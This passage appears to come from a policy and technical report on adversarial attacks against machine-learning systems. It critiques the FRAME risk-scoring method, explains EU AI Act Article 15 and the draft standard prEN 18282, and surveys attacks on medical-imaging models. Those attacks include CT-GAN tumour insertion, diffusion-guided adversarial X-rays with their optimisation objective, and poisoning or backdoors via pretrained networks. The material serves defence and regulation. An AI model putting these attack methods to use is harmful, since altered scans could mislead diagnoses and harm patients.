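The rankings in the table are more meaningful than comparisons of scores between rows. Feasibility is scaled so that the easiest attack on any system gets a 1, so the scores don't show how well protected the system is overall. If the easiest attack has a raw feasibility of 0.5 at one hospital and 0.05 at another, both are scaled to 1. An owner who makes every attack harder by the same factor may therefore see no change in the top score.

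The published scores suggest that this happens in practice. The highest score was 7.48 for both an email filter and a model that ranks product images, and 5.984 for both the review system and a model that ranks search results. The lower score is exactly 80% of the higher one, most likely because all four systems had the same top likelihood, 0.748, and differed only in how severe their owners considered the harm. That would be surprising, since the models process different kinds of data and face different attackers.

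FRAME can also mislead an owner comparing a system before and after a defence. To update a score after adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply it by the attack's success rate against models trained in this way. In their example that rate is 30%, so 5.984 becomes 1.795. But the old score already includes the original success rate, so the calculation counts success twice and makes the defence look better than it is. If the original rate was about 75%, replacing it with 30% would give 2.4.

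Other methods avoid relative scores. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for generative AI, rates likelihood from 1 (attacks that need large resources and have no public tools) to 5 (attacks that anyone can carry out with automated tools). *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) also replaces the owner's opinions with evidence. An assessor inspects items such as configuration files and security scans, and scores 62 controls from 0 to 3 against written definitions. If a core defence against an attack is missing, that attack gets the highest feasibility rating, whatever the results for other attacks.

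Huang and colleagues intended their method for comparing projects and tested it on five open-source ones. They gave every attack the same impact in these tests because they could not tell from public code where people use it. Their feasibility levels are easier to compare than FRAME's, but the tests left out the harm an attack would do, which is one of the main differences between a hospital and a bank.

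### The validation on six applications

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the highest-ranked attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning discussed each case and rated the results together.

| System | Attacker | Top-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating of overall accuracy |
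|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ranking | Supposed buyer | Evasion | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Email malware filter | Outside sender | Evasion | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Mobile network traffic control | Infected devices | Backdoor poisoning | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Product image ranking | Seller | Evasion | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Satellite beam control | Infected devices | Evasion | 7.389 | 10/10 |
| Product search ranking | Seller | Evasion | 5.984 | 8/10 |

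The average rating for overall accuracy was 9 out of 10. For the individual attacks in each top five, the experts' ratings averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance. The owners agreed with the rankings in all six cases.

These ratings are high, but the test was easy to pass. The experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their own opinions, and it is easier to approve a plausible list than to write one. In a stricter test, the experts would have ranked the attacks first, for comparison with FRAME's list. Two people would also have filled in the questionnaire for the same system, to see whether they got the same ranking. Three of the six systems are used in online shopping and two in telecommunications. None reads scans, detects payment fraud or drives a car, so the validation offers little direct evidence about the fields where the case for separate frameworks is strongest.

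People can also agree that an attack is serious without knowing how often it will happen. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) defines risk as the probability of an attack times its cost. FRAME estimates whether an attack would work if someone tried it, but not how likely anyone is to try.

That missing number, the share of inputs that are attacks, can decide whether a defence is worth having. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. Raff and colleagues calculate that a model resisting every attack is then worthwhile only if its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays above 94.05%, before counting the cost of training it. With fewer attacks, the acceptable loss of accuracy is even smaller. A bank could estimate the share of attacks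 from past fraud, but a hospital that has never detected an attack would have to guess.

### Fields with few studies

FRAME's success rates are only as reliable as the studies behind them, and 56% of the publications in its dataset concern computer vision. Another 21% concern cybersecurity, leaving less than a quarter for all other fields. More than 80% of the records describe attacks on integrity and 4% describe attacks on availability, so at most about 16% can concern privacy. A hospital concerned mainly with membership inference therefore has much less evidence to draw on than a carmaker concerned with evasion.

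Owners choose their field from cybersecurity, finance, speech, computer vision, text and networks. Medicine and driving are not options, so a scan reader and a pedestrian detector both count as computer vision. Their tasks may still separate them at first, since one classifies images and the other detects objects. Once FRAME relaxes its criteria, however, the estimate for the scan reader may be based on attacks against ordinary photographs. The list of conferences and journals makes this more likely, because it includes a transport journal but no medical imaging journal or conference.

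Finance has its own option, but few studies closely match a given fraud model. If FRAME finds only one exact match, the whole estimate depends on that study. If it finds none, it uses studies from other fields, even though the assumptions behind image attacks often fail for payments, as *FraudBench* points out.

Errors in the data also matter more when there are few records. With only two studies to average, one wrong success rate could move an attack several places up or down the ranking. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8.

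Laboratory results may also overstate the danger. Raff and colleagues cite realistic tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. FRAME distinguishes between levels of attacker knowledge, but it cannot correct for studies that made the attacker's task too easy.

A score such as 5.984 suggests a precision that the evidence behind it does not support. FRAME would be more useful to a hospital or a bank if each score came with the number of studies behind it, how closely they matched, and a range of plausible values. In a field with few studies, the ranking works best as a list of attacks to test on the actual system.

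### Can better answers replace separate frameworks?

Shapira and colleagues are right that a general method can capture much of the difference between fields through answers to a questionnaire. A bank worried about theft and a hospital worried about a leak of patient data can use the same formula. But this works only for differences that the questionnaire covers. The experts in the validation found that it has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although a monitoring system may notice an attacker who sends thousands.

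According to *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, attackers may avoid a highly successful attack because it is expensive, hard to set up or easy to notice. FRAME has questions about ease of access, but none about cost or concealment. Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* and created measures of exposure and severity specifically for self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues correctly object that such a scheme does not apply generally, but a carmaker may not need it to.

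Medical devices offer a precedent for a compromise. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for rating software weaknesses, was made for office IT, and its scores did not adequately reflect clinical conditions or patient safety. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, responded with its *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, which adds structured questions, decision diagrams and medical examples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the rubric as a tool for developing medical devices in October 2020. According to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*, the rubric has a separate series of questions for each part of the CVSS score.

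*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a healthcare system built on a language model. It gives CVSS-based scores to the individual steps of an attack, but organises them around three attacker's goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access.

Both cases keep a general score and change its inputs, which supports part of FRAME's argument. However, MITRE had to do more than reword the questions. It needed people who knew how a device fails in a clinic to decide what an analyst should look for. FRAME's automatic rewording cannot do this, because it keeps the original meaning of each question. A hospital can rate the harm of a wrong output "very high", but there is no written definition of whether that means a delayed diagnosis or a death. Two hospitals could therefore rate the same danger differently, so a medical version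 of the questionnaire would have to define the answers.

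## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

Unlike SecMLOps and FRAME, which are voluntary, Article 15 of the AI Act is binding. It sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The EU chose a general rule, with the same wording for all of these systems. However, the rule does not apply directly to some sectors, and in 2026 the EU institutions argued over whether to exclude more.

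### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its fifth paragraph deals with deliberate attacks. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

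- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as membership inference and model extraction
- model flaws, which are weaknesses in a model's design or settings that an attacker can exploit

The paragraph sets no numerical limits, such as a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack, and it lists no tests. It could hardly be more specific, because it covers products as different as scan readers, lifts and software for sorting job applications. But a manufacturer cannot tell from it whether a scan reader that loses ten percentage points of accuracy under attack is secure enough.

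The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also leaves it unclear whether Article 15 covers insiders. For example, a doctor who alters a scan to support a false insurance claim has permission to use the system, but not in this way. Guidelines or courts may have to settle the question.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A hospital can usually leave compliance with Article 15 to the manufacturer when it buys software that reads scans, but it may itself be the provider if it builds the software for its own patients.

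### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

The EU usually sets aims in law and leaves technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. They are two European standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their experts write a draft, and the members comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. Once the standard is published, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which makes it a harmonised standard under the Act.

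Once a harmonised standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose another method, but then it has to demonstrate compliance without this presumption. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so its text will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

So far EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard for the Act to have reached this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. It does not give one for Article 15.

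The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The CEN-CENELEC catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. No result of the enquiry appears to be public yet.

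The first version of prEN 18282 may be published with known faults. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee then deals with the comments only in the next version. The two organisations call this an exceptional and temporary measure. If they use it for prEN 18282, a hospital association that finds a gap in the text might have to wait for a second edition to see it fixed.

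The way these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The AI Act is free to read, but DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English draft of prEN 18282.

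### From circumstances to acceptance criteria

The draft covers only weaknesses that arise from AI itself. Servers, passwords and networks still need protection, but other standards cover them. Eight of the ten controls that Zhang and colleagues chose for their pedestrian detector would therefore fall outside the draft. A manufacturer that followed prEN 18282 alone would have a partly protected system.

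The provider first describes what the system is for, where and how people use it, and which assets need protection, such as training data and model weights. It then identifies the system's vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. For example, a manufacturer might run an online service that reads medical scans and returns a confidence score with each answer. The vulnerability is that the model gives higher confidence scores to scans it was trained on. The threat is a customer who uses the scores to infer whether a patient's scan was in the training data (membership inference), and the risk is that this reveals the patient's diagnosis.

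CEN-CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of the loss and the probability of the incident. This calls for estimating how likely anyone is to try the attack, which FRAME does not do. The provider decides which risks matter and which it can accept. The results feed into the general risk management that another article of the Act requires, so the draft does not create a second system.

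The next step is to choose measures. The draft has a separate part for each of the five items in Article 15, and each part has one short clause for each of five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. These 25 clauses are followed by one on generative AI. In the draft, a "measure" is any technical or organisational safeguard, and a "control" is a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. These terms can confuse readers who know other frameworks. The table gives invented examples for the scan reader.

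| Kind of measure | Against data poisoning | Against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training scans only from known hospitals | Train with differential privacy |
| Detect | Have a second radiologist check a sample of new labels | Look for accounts that send unusual series of scans |
| Respond | Stop retraining and set the suspect scans aside | Suspend the account |
| Resolve | Remove the bad scans and retrain from a clean copy | Retrain the model so that it reveals less |
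| Control | Have a radiologist confirm each result | Cap the number of queries per account |

The list of verbs is useful because much research on attacks focuses on prevention. For instance, the experiment on pedestrian detection did not measure how quickly a team would notice an attack or recover from it.

The draft follows the measures with clauses on tests for poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, and on combined tests in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Combined tests make sense, since the pedestrian detector did worst under two evasion attacks at once. For evasion, the draft lists the choice of attacks, the design of the test and the attacker's assumed knowledge separately. The perturbation budget has no heading of its own and presumably belongs to the design of the test. Another clause covers which events in a system's life should trigger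 testing. The provider then compares the results with acceptance criteria and documents each step.

### What the draft fixes and what it leaves to the provider

The draft standard gives every provider the same vocabulary, order of work, attack classes, kinds of measure and types of test. DIN describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". Each provider decides which attacks are relevant, how strong the test attacks should be and how much risk is acceptable. The provider of a system that reads medical scans and the provider of one that marks exams would therefore follow the same steps but end up with different measures.

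According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. However, the clause on acceptance criteria covers all attacks and all sectors in less than a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for X-rays and job applications. It more likely describes how a provider should set and justify its own.

That would allow the same problem as with the SecMLOps thresholds, which were based on what one detector could achieve. A provider that writes its own criteria after seeing its test results could set them just as leniently. An assessor would need some outside reference, such as results for comparable scan readers, to notice that the criteria are too lenient.

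The draft also allows exceptions. Its third principle recognises that security techniques are not equally mature for all types of AI system. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a standard with such a wide scope. A rigid rule could force a manufacturer to lose accuracy through adversarial training when it might reasonably prefer to have a radiologist check every result.

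The drawback is that two similar products may end up with quite different protection. Much depends on how strictly assessors interpret "reasonably attainable", and on whether they know enough about adversarial attacks to reject a weak justification. They might disagree, for example, on whether expense is an acceptable reason. A medical version of the standard could reduce this uncertainty by naming the techniques that manufacturers of scan-reading systems can normally be expected to use.

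Some of the general vocabulary also comes from image recognition. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and their example is noise added to an image. This definition fits an altered scan, but a sticker on a road sign is a large change to a small area, and a fraudster may change a payment completely. The definition of evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, so a careful provider would test for larger changes too. Other providers could cite the narrower definition of an adversarial example to justify skipping those tests.

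### Which of the three fields Article 15 reaches

The Act has two main routes to high-risk status, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws listed in Annex I. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Act treats medical imaging, driving and fraud detection each differently, as the table shows for the law after the 2026 amendments.

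| Field | Place in the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Autonomous driving | Annex I, Section B | No, but the Commission must take it into account in certain vehicle rules |
| Payment fraud detection | Exception to the credit-scoring entry in Annex III | No |

Medical devices are in Section A, where the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems apply alongside the product law. An AI system in this section is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body, and software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs one. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed only machinery from Section A and left both regulations on medical devices there.

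The manufacturer of a scan reader follows the usual procedure for medical devices, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. This is close to what Olbrechts proposed for MedTech Europe. Device assessors can check these requirements without first being approved under the AI Act, but they must apply for approval by 28 January 2028.

The details of the requirements for medical devices could still change. The Commission's power to limit requirements that overlap with medical device law covers Articles 9 to 15, including cybersecurity. Medical device law already requires IT security, but a general duty to keep software secure is not obviously equivalent to Article 15(5), which names data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 15(5) should therefore be harder to limit than rules on paperwork.

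Cars are in Section B, together with aircraft and trains, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The amended Act applies only its classification rule, an article on real-world testing and its final provisions to these products. Some rules on supervised test environments will apply later. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count a lane-assistance system as a safety component because its failure would endanger people. A car's pedestrian detector could therefore be a high-risk AI system in law without having to comply with Article 15.

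Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws. When the Commission writes certain detailed rules under them, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account. These provisions have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for the detailed rules. The European Union says the Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Until then, a carmaker that follows prEN 18282 would gain experience but no presumption of conformity under vehicle law.

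Fraud detection is outside the high-risk category. Annex III includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, but makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. The amending law changed Annexes I and VIII and added Annex XIV, but did not change Annex III, so the exception still stands. The exception depends on the AI's purpose, so if a bank used its fraud model's score to decide who gets a loan, it would probably be assessing creditworthiness, and Article 15 would apply to that use.

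The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, not by how often criminals attack them. Fraud detection therefore falls outside Article 15, even though its purpose is to counter criminals. Banks have cybersecurity duties under financial law instead, and they can adopt prEN 18282 voluntarily because its first principle allows its use for systems that are not high-risk.

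Some products can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under a rule in that law, which the amended AI Act now repeats, a high-risk system automatically satisfies this part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The rule makes little difference to the three fields compared here, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, and fraud detectors do not need the rule.

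### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Lawmakers then argued about whether AI in regulated products should come under the Act's horizontal rules, which apply across sectors, or under the law of each sector.

Industry's main complaint was double regulation. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks, document their products and pass an outside assessment. The AI Act adds requirements on many of the same subjects, with its own standards and procedure for approving assessors. BVMed called for a "sector-first" regime for this reason. The final law accepts part of the complaint. Its recitals, which give the reasons for the law, acknowledge that late standards and missing assessment structures made compliance more of a burden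 than expected. They also list duplicated testing, documentation and reporting among the costs to avoid.

The recitals also argue for a horizontal rule. AI brings its own risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and the Act is meant to add protection against them to existing product laws. It also lets companies include the checks it requires in their existing risk and quality management. On this view, a manufacturer only needs to add a chapter to its existing file.

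Vehicles provide another argument for horizontal rules. A product moved to Section B has less protection than under Article 15 until its sector's law includes rules on data poisoning and evasion. Security researchers also find similar weaknesses in models that read medical scans and models that read street scenes, so separate lawmakers would repeat much of the same work. This argument is convincing for a shared list of attacks and order of work, but weaker for shared pass marks, because setting them requires knowing how a wrong answer harms a patient or a pedestrian.

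The European Parliament initially sided with the sectors. On 26 March 2026 it adopted amendments that would have moved all the product laws in Section A to Section B (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Article 15 would no longer have applied directly to any products covered by those laws, including medical devices. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped for a deal with the member states in late April, but the disagreement over Annex I delayed it.

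They reached a compromise on 6 May, and the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). On 16 June the European Parliament replaced its March amendments with the compromise text. The law entered into force on 27 July.

The machinery law was the only product law to move. The recitals refer to "the specific nature of machinery" without explaining why machinery is more of a special case than lifts or medical devices, so the choice looks like a political compromise. The original proposal would have amended the AI Act and the civil aviation law. The final version also amends the machinery law, and that amendment contains the conditions for the move.

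The conditions for machinery are stricter than those for cars. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15. They must give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the machinery authorities will presume that a manufacturer complies if it follows the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Machinery manufacturers could therefore use prEN 18282, the general standard, once the Commission has cited it, even though their sector has formally left the general regime.

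The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, but they could still move to Section B. The Commission proposed the move in December 2025 as part of a revision of the two device regulations, which follows its own legislative procedure. If Parliament and the member states agree, an AI system that reads medical scans would be in much the same legal position as a pedestrian detector. Its protection against adversarial attacks would then depend on what the Commission writes into device law, and on whether lawmakers set a deadline as they did for machinery.

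As a compromise, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. According to the recitals, these documents should build on the harmonised standards for both laws. A joint document for medical devices could keep the steps of prEN 18282 and add the attacks, tests and evidence that matter for scans. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the two sets of duties.

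### The new dates

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because national authorities and standards such as prEN 18282 were not ready. If prEN 18282 comes out in January 2027 and the Commission cites it soon afterwards, device manufacturers will have about a year and a half to apply it.

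A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

This arrangement is common in product law but suits security badly. A lift that was safe in 2028 will probably still be safe in 2032 if the owner maintains it, but a scan reader that resisted the known attacks of 2028 may be easy to fool by then, even though nothing in it has changed. The rule could also discourage repairs, because a manufacturer that discovers a weakness might hesitate to redesign the model if the change would bring it under Article 15 for the first time.

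## Medical imaging: attacks on scans and the rules for devices

A model that analyzes medical scans depends on a chain of machines and people, most of them in place before the hospital bought the model. An attacker can therefore reach the model through equipment that the model's manufacturer does not control.

### The path of a scan

In a typical hospital, a CT, MRI or X-ray machine turns its measurements into an image and saves it with the patient's details as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. The machine sends the file over the hospital's network to an image archive, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The archive passes a copy to the model, which may run in the hospital or on the manufacturer's servers. The model returns a finding, a probability or a priority. A radiologist then opens the scan, often with the model's result beside it, and writes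 the report.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Poison images or labels, or plant a backdoor in a pretrained model | A way to contribute to a dataset or to a supplier's model |
| Scanner | Alter the image before the machine saves it | Physical access or a maintenance login |
| Hospital network | Replace the scan on its way to the archive | A device connected to the network |
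| Archive | Alter stored scans or swap two patients' scans | A stolen or legitimate login |
| Model | Copy the model, or infer whose scans were in the training data | An account that can send queries |
| Result | Change or delete the model's answer | Access to the hospital's records system |

The archive and the network are the obvious weak points. According to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), more than 90% of healthcare institutions have such an archive, and many of these archives lack modern security features. An attacker who can rewrite the result does not need an adversarial example.

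### Who would gain from an attack

Money is the most plausible motive for altering a scan, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues drew attention to it in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Some American clinics already exaggerate diagnoses on their bills. If an insurer used a model to check whether a scan justified an operation, a dishonest clinic could alter the scan until it passed. The clinic would control the image and know which result it wanted, and the insurer might never have a radiologist look at the scan.

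A saboteur might want a particular patient, such as a politician, to receive a wrong diagnosis. An extortionist could claim to have altered an unknown number of scans in an archive and demand money to reveal which ones. Thieves would want the patient records. Data breaches in US healthcare exposed nearly 50 million records in 2022, as Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note.

There appears to be no public record of an adversarial-example attack on an imaging model in clinical use. The documented harm comes from ordinary cyberattacks. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers seeking to market a device, cites the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospitals and medical devices around the world. It also cites a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere.

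The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that never checks for altered scans will not find any. Hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026). Even so, such attacks are probably rare, because someone who can change files in the archive can also swap two patients' scans, or encrypt everything and demand a ransom, and neither requires any knowledge of machine learning. A hospital's threat model should probably rank these simpler attacks higher, whereas an insurer that checks claims automatically should worry more about adversarial examples.

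### Altered scans that deceive models and radiologists

Research on this problem dates to two studies from 2019. Finlayson and colleagues attacked models that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. Their pixel changes were too small for a doctor to notice, and the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, according to Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska.

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used a generative network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and declared 94% of the patients healthy when their tumours had been removed from the scans. After the researchers told them about the attack, the figures for a new set of scans were still 60% and 87%. With a hospital's permission, the team also connected a small computer to the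 cable from a CT scanner and intercepted real scans.

These two attacks need different defences. Pixel noise causes the model to misread the scan but does not change the radiologist's reading, so a more robust model or a careful radiologist can stop the attack. An added tumour misleads both because it is visible in the image. Adversarial training would not help, since a model that reports the tumour is working correctly. The hospital would need proof that the scan has not been altered since the machine took it.

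Later work has combined the two approaches, using image generators to produce changes that look natural but deceive only the model. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from text descriptions. Their program compresses an X-ray, adds some random noise, and has Stable Diffusion remove the noise again under the guidance of a short text prompt. One word in the prompt is a placeholder whose numerical meaning the program can adjust. It adjusts this meaning until the rebuilt X-ray makes the target model give a wrong answer. For a model that looks for one disease, the search amounts to:

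$$\min_{e}\; L\big(F(G(x,e)),\, 1-y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x,e)\approx x$$

Here *x* is the original X-ray, *e* the numerical form of the prompt, *G* the image generator and *F* the model under attack. The correct answer *y* is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so 1 − *y* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The loss *L* is small when the model gives that wrong answer. This attacker searches for a prompt instead of a pixel change, and has no perturbation budget. The only limit is that the new image must resemble the original, and the program keeps the closest match among the images that fool the model.

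Pal and colleagues tested three common types of neural network on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and recognising 15 diagnostic labels at once. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The attacks they compared included FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that causes an error.

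| Task and network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 15 labels, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 15 labels, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
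| 15 labels, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The generated images did the most damage in every row and also looked the most like the originals. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.91, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.52 for FGSM. But the margin over the older attacks may be exaggerated. PGD is stronger than FGSM and should do at least as much damage, but it did less in three of the six rows, which suggests that Pal and colleagues did not run the standard attacks at full strength.

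A clinician then compared the altered X-rays with the originals. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the images for atelectasis, but for only 73.8% with 15 labels. A model that changes its answer when the diagnosis has changed may be right, so counting these cases as errors makes the attack look stronger than it is. Pal and colleagues call the comparison an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

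The attack is also white-box, since the program needs the model's gradients. An attacker with access to a hospital's archive but no copy of the model would have to craft the altered images using a substitute model. The experiment did not test whether the altered images also work against a second model.

Defences helped only a little. For the EfficientNet model with 15 labels, blurring the images raised the AUROC under the new attack from 0.44 to 0.46, and JPEG compression had about the same effect. Adversarial training raised it to 0.49 or 0.54, depending on the share of altered images in the training data. Even these scores are close to guessing and far below the 0.80 the model reached without an attack.

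### Detecting and preventing alterations

If a model cannot resist altered scans, a hospital could try to detect them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose a simple check, which is to add a little random noise to the scan and see how much the model's answer changes. Noise hardly affects the answer for a genuine scan. An adversarial change is a delicate pattern, however, and the noise disrupts it, so the answer tends to swing back towards the correct one. The check raises an alarm if

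$$\big|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\big| > 2\sigma, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.03^2)$$

Here *F(x)* is the model's output for the scan *x*, and η is random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range. The developers first measure how much the same noise changes the output for genuine scans, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes.

The check was tested with three networks, four attacks and three public collections: chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, it caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the genuine ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with one of the networks.

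Attacks are presumably rare, so even a false alarm rate of 3% would make most alarms false. If one scan in 10,000 were an attack, the hospital would get about 300 false alarms for each real attack, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. The developers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the check then misses more attacks.

All four attacks compared here are standard and add a fine pattern to the pixels. An attacker who knows about the check could look for a change that survives the noise. Generated images might also pass the check, because their changes are part of the picture instead of a layer on top of it. Blurring and compression worked poorly against the attack by Pal and colleagues, which also suggests that the noise check could miss some attacks, although nobody seems to have tested it against that one.

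Digital signatures would be a more reliable defence against changes on the network or in the archive. The scanner would attach a cryptographic code to each file, and the model's software would reject any file whose code did not match. The check works however natural an alteration looks, so it would also stop the tumours that Mirsky and colleagues added to scans. This general control suits hospitals well because almost every genuine scan comes from a known machine, whereas a self-driving car has to recognise road signs, which cannot provide signatures.

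Signatures do not protect against someone who controls the scanner or holds its signing key, and they do not help an insurer who receives images from a dishonest clinic. The FDA notes in its guidance that cryptographic checks show that nobody has changed the data, but not that the data are valid.

### Scarce data and patient privacy

Labelled scans are scarce because experts have to label them and privacy rules limit sharing. The chest X-ray collection that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used has 5,856 images, 624 of them for testing, so a 3% false alarm rate on the test set would be about 19 images. Like many developers with little data, they started from networks already trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the last layers on scans. A backdoor in such a network could end up in many medical products. A poisoned public dataset could also affect many products, since many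 teams train on the same few collections.

Scarce data also makes adversarial training reduce accuracy more. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) found that adversarial training on images of skin lesions reduced the success of evasion attacks by 58%, but also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12%. They report a smaller loss when they added filters that clean the images first, but they give conflicting figures for it, writing both that the model kept 89% of its original accuracy and that it lost only 3%. The study gives few details of its method, so it supports the general point that making a model more robust reduces its accuracy better than it supports any exact figure. In medicine, this loss of accuracy affects every patient, including those whose scans nobody has attacked.

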